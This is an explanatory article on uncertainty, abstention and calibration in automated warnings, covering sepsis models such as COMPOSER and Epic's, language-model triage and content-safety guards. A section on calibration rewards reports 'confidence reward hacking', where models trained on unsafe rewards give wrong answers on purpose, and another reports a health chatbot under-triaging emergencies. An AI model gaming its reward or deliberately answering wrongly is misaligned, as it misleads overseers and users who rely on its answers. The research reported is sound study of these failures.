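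Part of the dispute is about definitions. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one giving an event a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, and close to a minimum if it means the number of models that remain. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) adds that current methods count a model's systematic errors as ambiguity in the data. A developer who fits a straight line to a curved relationship may then conclude that the data are noisy, when a better model would remove the error.

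Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, contradicts the usual formula for it. Suppose all of an app's training photographs come from Europe, and a mushroom species on another continent is either always edible or always deadly, with equal probability. The formula counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, although more European photographs can never reduce it and one laboratory test would remove it.

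Disagreement can fail entirely to reveal such a gap. If developers train networks in advance on many similar problems, as they do for TabPFN, every well-trained network answers 50%, so the networks agree and the case looks merely ambiguous. Young trained eight small networks on a noisier version of this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. In ensembles trained on a single data set, disagreement can depend on the random starting values. Young shows that for linear models with more adjustable numbers than training cases, doubling the size of those values quadruples the variance of the predictions, although the data are the same.

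High disagreement among networks is a good reason to refer a case, but low disagreement is weak evidence that the case is familiar. Networks trained on the same data can all be confidently wrong in the same way.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs directly

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that a system should separately estimate how likely an input is to come from the population it was trained on. They ran a five-network ensemble on a set of familiar photographs mixed with images of house numbers. The house numbers were concentrated among the most uncertain images, but many familiar photographs were there too, and the networks didn't consistently disagree more about the house numbers. This seems to conflict with the large difference Zamyatin and colleagues measured, probably because Aldomà and colleagues compared images with similar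 total uncertainty, while Zamyatin and colleagues compared averages over whole collections.

Out-of-distribution detectors test directly for unfamiliar inputs, usually with a single network. The simplest flags every case for which the network's confidence is low. Another measures how far the network's internal summary of a case is from the average summary for each training category, adjusting for how much the summaries within each category vary.

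Energy-based detectors use the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Softmax gives the mushroom photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0 the same scores as one with logits of −2, −4 and −5. But the logarithm of the summed exponentials is 3.17 for the first photograph and −1.83 for the second, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Developers can also train a network to give all categories equal scores on a collection of unrelated images, but this helps only with inputs somewhat like those images.

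These detectors need much less computation than an ensemble and sometimes do better. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), both a confidence threshold and an ensemble had difficulty with ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories. Two methods that estimate how densely training cases surround a new one did reasonably well. But the usefulness of a distance depends on how well the network's internal summary of a case captures the differences that matter. If training never required the network to use the base of the stem, a deadly species that differs from an edible one only there will register as familiar. A detector may also flag a well-known species because of unusual lighting.

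### Chow's rule

Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, treats abstaining as one more action with its own cost. Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a referral costs d. If the confidence is calibrated, answering has an expected cost of 1 − confidence. Abstaining is cheaper when

d < 1 − confidence, which means confidence < 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, a classifier should abstain when deciding would do more harm on average than referring the case. If a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.9. With only two categories, its confidence in the more likely one is never below 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile if a referral is at least half as bad as an error.

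The rule needs adjusting when one kind of error is worse. Let a false alarm cost 1, a missed danger L and a referral d, and let p be the probability of danger. Staying silent costs pL on average and warning costs 1 − p, so referral is the cheapest choice when

d / L < p < 1 − d

For example, a hospital might consider a missed case of sepsis 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a further test 0.3 times as bad. If the test is always right, the expected costs for two patients are:

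| | Risk of 3% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.57 | 3.80 |
| Further test | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Warning | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The test is the best choice for risks between 1.6% and 70%. Without a test, the warning threshold would be 5%, and the hospital would send home the patient with a 3% risk. The original form of Chow's rule would do the same, because the classifier is 97% confident that this patient is healthy. A confidence threshold works well when both kinds of error are equally harmful, but it sends too few low-risk patients for testing when a missed illness would do much more harm than a false alarm.

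The best choice also depends on the accuracy of the further test. If the test misses 10% of septic patients, its expected loss rises to 0.3 + 1.9p, and the range of sepsis probabilities for which it is the best choice shrinks to 1.8%–24%. Above 24%, warning at once is better because the test could wrongly clear a septic patient.

Chow's rule assumes calibrated scores, so it can't catch an unfamiliar case that gets a confidence of 0.99. Dietterich therefore recommends calibrated probabilities for ambiguous cases and an outlier detector for categories missing from the training data.

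### The risk–coverage curve

Selective classification means answering some cases and abstaining on the rest. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) describe it with two numbers. Selective risk is the error rate among answered cases, and coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers. This coverage is different from the coverage of prediction sets. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes. Three points on the curve of an invented classifier with 1,000 cases show the trade-off between the two.

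| Cases answered | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% |
| 800 | 35 | 4.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

A classifier with a low selective risk can still miss dangerous cases. If the 500 answered cases include only five cancers, and the five remaining errors are all missed cancers, the classifier misses every cancer it doesn't refer. Developers of warning systems should therefore plot the miss rate as well as the error rate.

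Xu and colleagues combine abstention with conformal risk control to guarantee a limit on the average loss among answered cases. Choosing which cases to answer can break the assumption that old and new cases are exchangeable, so their exact method includes the new case when it sets the confidence threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover the cases the classifier refers elsewhere, whose safety depends on the person or test that receives them.

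Abstention can also widen the gap in error rates between groups of people. Suppose a classifier abstains on the 220 of 1,000 patients it is least sure about. This removes hesitant errors but leaves confident ones, so it helps one group more than another if their errors differ in confidence. The classifier might make confident errors in the smaller group, for instance, because it relies on a sign of disease that is misleading there.

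| | Error rate without abstention | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90 of 900 (10%) | 18 of 700 (2.6%) |
| Smaller group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| All patients | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 36 of 780 (4.6%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the gap between the groups doubles to 20 percentage points. The smaller group's error rate among answered cases rises because the classifier mostly refers patients in that group it had classified correctly. A separate curve for each group would reveal the problem.

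### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, but people are better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer takes this into account during training. The training data contain a person's answer to each case as well as the correct one. When the system answers, its training penalty depends on its own error, and when it defers, the penalty depends on the person's error plus the cost of asking. The best policy is to defer when

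chance that the classifier is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + cost of asking

Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of blurred scans and 90% of scans that show a metal implant, while a doctor is right on 65% and 99% respectively. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would send the blurred scans to the doctor and leave the implant scans to the classifier. With 100 scans of each type, the doctor would make 35 errors and the classifier 10, for a total of 45. If the doctor took the implant scans instead, the classifier would make 30 errors and the doctor 1, for a total of 31.

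A classifier that learns when to defer to a person needs many cases that the person has already judged, and a hospital may have few. Its rule for deferring also depends on who made those judgements. If new doctors are better at reading blurred scans, or a heavier workload makes everyone less accurate, the classifier may defer the wrong cases until someone retrains it.

### A sepsis model that returns "indeterminate"

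*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a program developed at the University of California San Diego that predicts sepsis but gives no risk score for patients who are too unfamiliar. Every hour, a neural network condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. The program compares this list separately with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. A patient fails a comparison if at most 5% of the stored examples are at least as unusual as the patient. If the patient fails both comparisons, the program returns "indeterminate".

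In a study of 515,720 patients, researchers tested COMPOSER on records from two hospital systems. It returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of the hourly checks on non-septic patients and 8% of those on septic patients. Both shares exceed 5%, probably because the developers chose the stored examples partly for having few missing measurements and small prediction errors, so the examples don't represent all patients. In the median patient group, only 1.1% of septic patients got "indeterminate" at every check during the period before and around the onset of sepsis that the study counted as septic.

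At the hospital system that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than a plain neural network.

| | Plain network, false alarms per patient-hour | COMPOSER, false alarms per patient-hour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.296 | 0.043 | 85% |
| Emergency departments | 0.172 | 0.038 | 78% |

In an intensive care unit with 20 beds, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to just under one. Abstention can't explain the whole drop, because COMPOSER also differs from the plain network in other ways, such as giving less weight to old measurements. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The study gives positive predictive values in intensive care of 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network. But only about 3% of the hourly checks there were septic, so the plain network, with 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour, could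 have a positive predictive value of at most about 9%. A review by Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, rates the study's risk of bias as moderate.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from one with a low score. They suggest recommending further laboratory tests in some indeterminate cases. A hospital could also track the monthly share of indeterminate results, since a rise may mean that its patients or records have changed and the model needs adjusting.

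*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it alerted nurses. In the five months after its introduction, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted from earlier trends. The study wasn't randomised, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. It also didn't test a version of COMPOSER that never abstains, so it can't show whether abstention saved any lives.

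*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER that refers ambiguous cases to a second program. The system warns at once if a patient's score is 0.75 or higher. For scores from 0.5 up to 0.75, a language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for symptoms, and the system then weighs sepsis against other conditions that resemble it. On 1,746 past emergency visits, this raised the positive predictive value from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. In live use on 754 visits, the positive predictive value was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions had a sensitivity of 70.8%. The second program could settle ambiguous cases because the notes contained information that the measurements lacked.

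## How well do language models state their uncertainty?

The second program in the later version of COMPOSER is a language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. Developers also use such models to sort patients by urgency, customers' messages by topic and posts by whether they are harmful. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities differ from the one a hospital needs, which is the probability that a patient is in danger.

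### Three ways to get a probability

The method that needs the least computation uses the score of the answer token. The instructions list the options, such as A for "emergency" and B for "can wait", and the scores of the tokens "A" and "B" serve as probabilities. This works best if the model answers at once. If it reasons first, it may write "so this patient can wait" before giving its answer. The token "B" then gets a score close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was, because the score measures only how well the letter fits the text before it.

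Another method runs the model several times on the same case, choosing tokens at random in proportion to their scores, and measures confidence by the share of runs that reach the same answer. Each run can reason differently, so disagreement between runs can reveal uncertainty that a single run doesn't show. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) compares this method with token probability on acute-care cases. When a program accepted the half of the cases with the highest agreement over five runs, 98.9% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 89.8% when it used token probability. When at least 98% of accepted answers had to be right, the program could accept 61% of cases using agreement and none using token probability.

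Running a model five times to see whether its answers agree takes five times as much computation as running it once, and it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model answers "can wait" in all five runs for a patient with an emergency, the full agreement makes the wrong answer look certain.

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a number. This works even if the company that runs the model hides the token scores. But the stated number is generated text, and learning to predict text doesn't ensure that answers marked "90%" are right nine times in ten. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from each of three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence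 below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at high values as the right ones did. A rule that sent every answer below 0.5 to a person would have caught almost none of the errors.

### Calibration about meaning

A language model can answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of one answer is spread over many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by researchers at Apple, groups the wordings by meaning. The researchers sample many answers to a question, use another language model to reduce each one to a short standard form, and count how many share each form. If 70% of the samples mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of its answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

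Researchers tested models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models, which developers train only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them to be.

The explanation extends Błasiok and colleagues' argument that training should remove miscalibration if simply adjusting the scores would lower the loss. For an overconfident language model, the adjustment would lower the probability of every wording of its most frequent answer.

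However, a language model produces one token at a time, so to make this adjustment it has to compute, before the first token, how likely the finished answer is to mean "Paris". It can do that for a short answer, but not for one that depends on a page of reasoning it has yet to write. The theory therefore predicts that written reasoning breaks semantic calibration even in base models, and the experiments confirmed this. Calibration also broke down in models tuned with reinforcement learning to follow instructions. The researchers prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss, but they have only partial proofs that ordinary training reaches that point.

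These results offer little reassurance about chatbots, because most of them have had the later training and many reason before they answer.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards raise confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 70% of messages of a certain kind are unsafe and the model can't tell which. If it answers "unsafe" in 70% of its runs, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always answers "unsafe", it is right 70% of the time. This reward therefore pushes the probability of "unsafe" towards 1, whereas log loss would be lowest at 0.7. After such training, both the token probability and the agreement among runs indicate certainty, even though the model is right only 70% of the time.

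Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the log loss of the correct answer token. The researchers, most of them at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, trained three sizes of Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3. The table shows their results for the largest model.

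| | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge, accuracy | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Everyday knowledge, ECE | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| Safe or unsafe messages, accuracy | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Safe or unsafe messages, ECE | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |

If the expected calibration error (ECE) on the messages is all overconfidence, the average confidence was 99.1% before reinforcement learning and 99.5% after it. The ECE fell only because more answers were right.

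Yaldiz and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning could have found better-calibrated answers to reward. They sampled 64 answers per question from the starting models and found no calibrated ones, because the written reasoning had already determined the decision. They therefore changed the training to adjust the probability of the answer token directly. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 0.09 and kept the gain in accuracy.

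### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers can instead have the model state a confidence c with each answer and make the reward depend on both. A Brier penalty alone won't do, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. The usual solution is to add the penalty, multiplied by a weight k, to the reward for being right:

reward for a right answer = 1 − k(1 − c)²

reward for a wrong answer = −kc²

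If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c = p, its expected reward is

p − kp(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, scores 0. With a weight of 2, the best honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average. The model therefore scores higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. A triage program that displayed only the answer would show a wrong category for those difficult patients.

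Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They show that the Brier version is safe only if the weight is at most 1. With a weight of 1, the expected reward is p², which is never negative.

A log penalty can reward deliberate errors at any weight k. If c is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 + k ln c and a wrong one earns k ln(1 − c), so the reward for a right answer falls without limit as c approaches 0. At a weight of 1, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on questions with less than about a 65% chance of success. At a weight of 0.1, this happens only below about 0.012%.

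Tan and colleagues prove which rewards rule out such gains. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer, g(c) the reward for a wrong one, and f′ and g′ their rates of change. The rewards are safe exactly when

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

The equality ensures that no other stated confidence earns more than the true probability. The sign ensures that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The condition near 0 ensures that a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier weight of 2, these rewards are −1 and 0, respectively, so the condition fails.

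A reward of 1 or 0 for correctness alone passes this test, but it gives the model no reason to state any particular confidence. If the common value in the formula is always below 0, only stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward. One such reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 then gets −3.6, compared with −0.98 under the Brier version with a weight of 1, so a model that isn't sure of its own accuracy does better to err towards underconfidence.

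In experiments with reading and mathematics questions, Tan and colleagues found that models exploited unsafe rewards on some questions, while the safe rewards were resistant to exploitation.

However, a safe reward doesn't guarantee useful confidence. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 with the Brier reward at a weight of 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but the stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, and it adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. A value stated in one answer out of 1,000 therefore hardly influences training, even if it would be the right one.

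The researchers' remedy is to add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The target confidence for an answer is halfway between its score and the share of right answers to that question. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average target is 0.6, the same as the share of right answers. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, but learns to imitate the reasoning of right answers only. On 16 sets of test questions, this step improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

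### Decision models for triage

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes some newer models, called decision models, that work without generating text. They take a text and a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer in one or a few passes through the network. The name "System 1" comes from Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Decision models can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a text-generating model typically needs half a second to five seconds. One of them is Jev, which TypeSafe AI trains with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions.

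*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with four general language models. All five researchers list a university or medical school, not TypeSafe, as their affiliation. The test reveals each patient's case in stages, and at each stage the model chooses among self-care, nonurgent care, urgent care and asking for more information. Jev had the lowest (best) Brier score of the five models, 0.610. Assigning equal probabilities to all four options would score 0.750. Jev's probabilities were still far from calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.226.

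Jev identified 22 of the 26 points where the patient needed urgent care, but only 3 of the 37 where there was too little information for any recommendation. The other models identified between 0 and 10 of those 37. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it flagged 36 of the 37, but it also flagged more than half of the 98 points where there was enough.

A threshold fitted on other cases gave a better balance between missed points and false alarms. The researchers set it to flag at most 10% of the points with sufficient information. On new patients, the separate question then caught 26 of the 37 points with insufficient information and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 98, or 15%, which was above the 10% limit. Rewording the question changed between 15 and 17 of the 135 decisions.

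Models in other tests also often failed to abstain when they should have. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compares 23 models on 15 medical data sets and reports that even the most accurate ones were poor at recognising when none of the offered answers was right. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), most of the decision models recognised only 6% to 27% of the customer requests that fitted none of the listed topics. Google's Gemini-Decision-1 recognised 87%, so the weakness isn't inherent in this kind of model.

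The largest of these triage studies supports a limited role for decision models. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models on 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones. The best models chose the right level of urgency in 72.1% of the synthetic cases. In the real cases, they agreed with an existing triage algorithm 56.1% of the time. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the algorithm can be wrong too.

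The models did better at spotting emergencies early in an assessment. The best one separated emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.87, using a patient's age and similar details, main complaints, risk factors and answers to questions about warning signs. With a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the rest would continue with the full list of questions. Bontrup concludes that decision models should shorten such assessments, not replace the triage software.

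If the 5% margin covers all decisions together, it doesn't limit the share of emergencies that the program misses. Good calibration doesn't prevent such misses either. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) reports that a decision model was much better calibrated on chest X-rays and CT scans than the general model it was built on, but that both missed rare findings. The paper concludes that such models need calibration on local cases and suitable thresholds before radiologists can use them.

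Having a person check a model's doubtful answers can raise accuracy, but it may save little reading if those answers are spread across most cases. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026), decision models answered 25 questions about each report. When a reviewer checked every answer that one of the models gave a probability below 0.95, accuracy rose to 99.3% and the reviewer saw 40% of the answers. But at every threshold from 0.8 upwards, at least 89% of reports contained an answer that needed checking.

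### Chatbots and emergencies

Many people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and get advice that doesn't include a probability. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 cases that doctors wrote, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

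Not all medical chatbots fail this way. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that looks up sources before it answers. They found that its errors tended towards too much urgency. They also note that ChatGPT Health was susceptible to social anchoring, for example when a relative remarked that the symptoms were minor.

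Human triage also misses emergencies. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) cites an audit of 5.3 million visits to American emergency departments, in which staff assigned too low an urgency in 3.3% of cases. That figure isn't comparable with the chatbot's 52%, because it is a share of all visits, not of emergencies. A closer comparison is with patients who turned out to need a life-saving intervention, about a third of whom staff did not put in the most urgent category on arrival.

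Even this comparison is rough, because emergency staff can see and examine the patient, while the chatbot was given written descriptions chosen to test it. The 52% is strong evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss serious emergencies, but not an estimate of how often it does so among real users.

### Content-safety classifiers

Companies that run chatbots often add a guard model, a classifier that labels users' requests and the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. Most guards are language models that produce the label as a token, so overconfidence affects them too. The Qwen3 model that Yaldiz and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning was wrong on about 11 of every 100 messages. If its average confidence was 99.5%, its confidence was below 90% on at most about 5 of every 100 messages, so sending all of those to a human moderator would have missed at least 6 of the 11 errors.

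In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that guards can become confident for the wrong reason. They showed several guards a request one word at a time and recorded the "unsafe" score. The score jumped at the phrase "credit card details", even in a request about a fictional person's card, and moving the phrase elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict. The researchers argue that a guard trained to predict only one label token can rely on such phrases and ignore the rest of the text.

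LLaDA-Guard reverses the usual task of predicting a label from a message. It hides parts of the message and measures how well it can fill them in, once with the label "unsafe" and once with the label "safe". The difference between the two log probabilities serves as the logit of the risk, so every word of the message affects the estimate. LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, though this comparison comes from LLaDA-Guard's developers.

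The conversion to a probability also assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common, so a company that receives few unsafe messages has to correct the scores for the base rate.

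## How have automated warnings performed in hospitals and on the road?

Much of the evidence on automated warnings in real use comes from sepsis alerts in American hospitals. A program rechecks each patient's records every few minutes and warns staff when the patient's risk score reaches a threshold. Timing matters as much as accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. An alert therefore helps only if it arrives before staff notice the problem themselves.

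### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a sepsis prediction model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model, a form of logistic regression, gave every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

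*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) describes an independent test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

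Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

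The reply about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of septic patients it already missed. Changing the threshold also couldn't have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model. It flagged about 6,900 hospitalisations, or 38 for each of these patients, and a hospital might accept that if a nurse can check a patient in two minutes.

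Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which show that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not when it began. The researchers used clinical criteria that included a time of onset. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

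### Alerts that come too late

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the same model in live use at two public emergency departments in Houston. In 2023, doctors and nurses there saw an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. Of the flagged patients, 2,253 had sepsis at some point, but in half of these cases the alert appeared only after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

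The results depend heavily on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct.

| Sepsis counts if it occurs | Correct alerts | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours of the alert | 550 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| At any time during the stay | 2,253 | 41.5% | 31.4% |

Even 14.7% is too high, because the count of septic patients excludes 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six hours. With them included, the alert gave a timely warning for about 10% of all septic patients.

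Alerts came late partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise in response to their suspicion. A score that rises after the doctor has acted can rank patients very accurately without giving the doctor any new information.

Researchers can test how much a model adds to clinicians' judgment by discarding every score that came after the first sign of clinical suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that Epic's first sepsis model couldn't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before treatment. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the model's success rate as 87% with all data, 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with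 data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, in which case 53% is close to chance.

In another study of timing, researchers concluded that Epic's model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised it, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic answered that its model was the most accurate of the scoring systems in the study. That can be true even if the predictions came late, so the answer didn't address the timing problem.

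### The updated model

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. It uses boosted decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the septic patients.

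| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The researchers also compared the two versions using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). The new version still did much better, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

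The 60% figure overstates how many patients the model can help. The model's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These were 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. If the model can't warn about them, it caught about 42% of Michigan's septic patients. Missing them may matter less than it seems, since many people who are septic on arrival are probably visibly ill.

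The model's alerts could also have made the results look better. Sepsis counted only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to order both. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running a retrained copy at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and neighbouring areas without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC over 198,494 encounters was 0.89, within the range found at the four health systems.

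That high figure is due in large part to easy cases. In 68% of the encounters, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among admitted patients, the AUC was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, a much larger drop than Wong and colleagues had found. Discarding scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

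The results also changed with the definition of sepsis. Under three standard definitions, between 1.2% and 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. When a hospital compares two products by their published AUCs, any difference may therefore come from different definitions of sepsis.

The scores aren't probabilities either, and Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) they found was 0.05, which is large for a population where 2.9% of patients had sepsis. In practice, under the thresholds in the table, a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth.

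Performance also depends on the patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The new version shows a similar pattern. It was weakest at the two health systems that each contributed only one hospital, a large specialist one. Dutta and colleagues also found that it ranked patients better in the emergency department than in intensive care.

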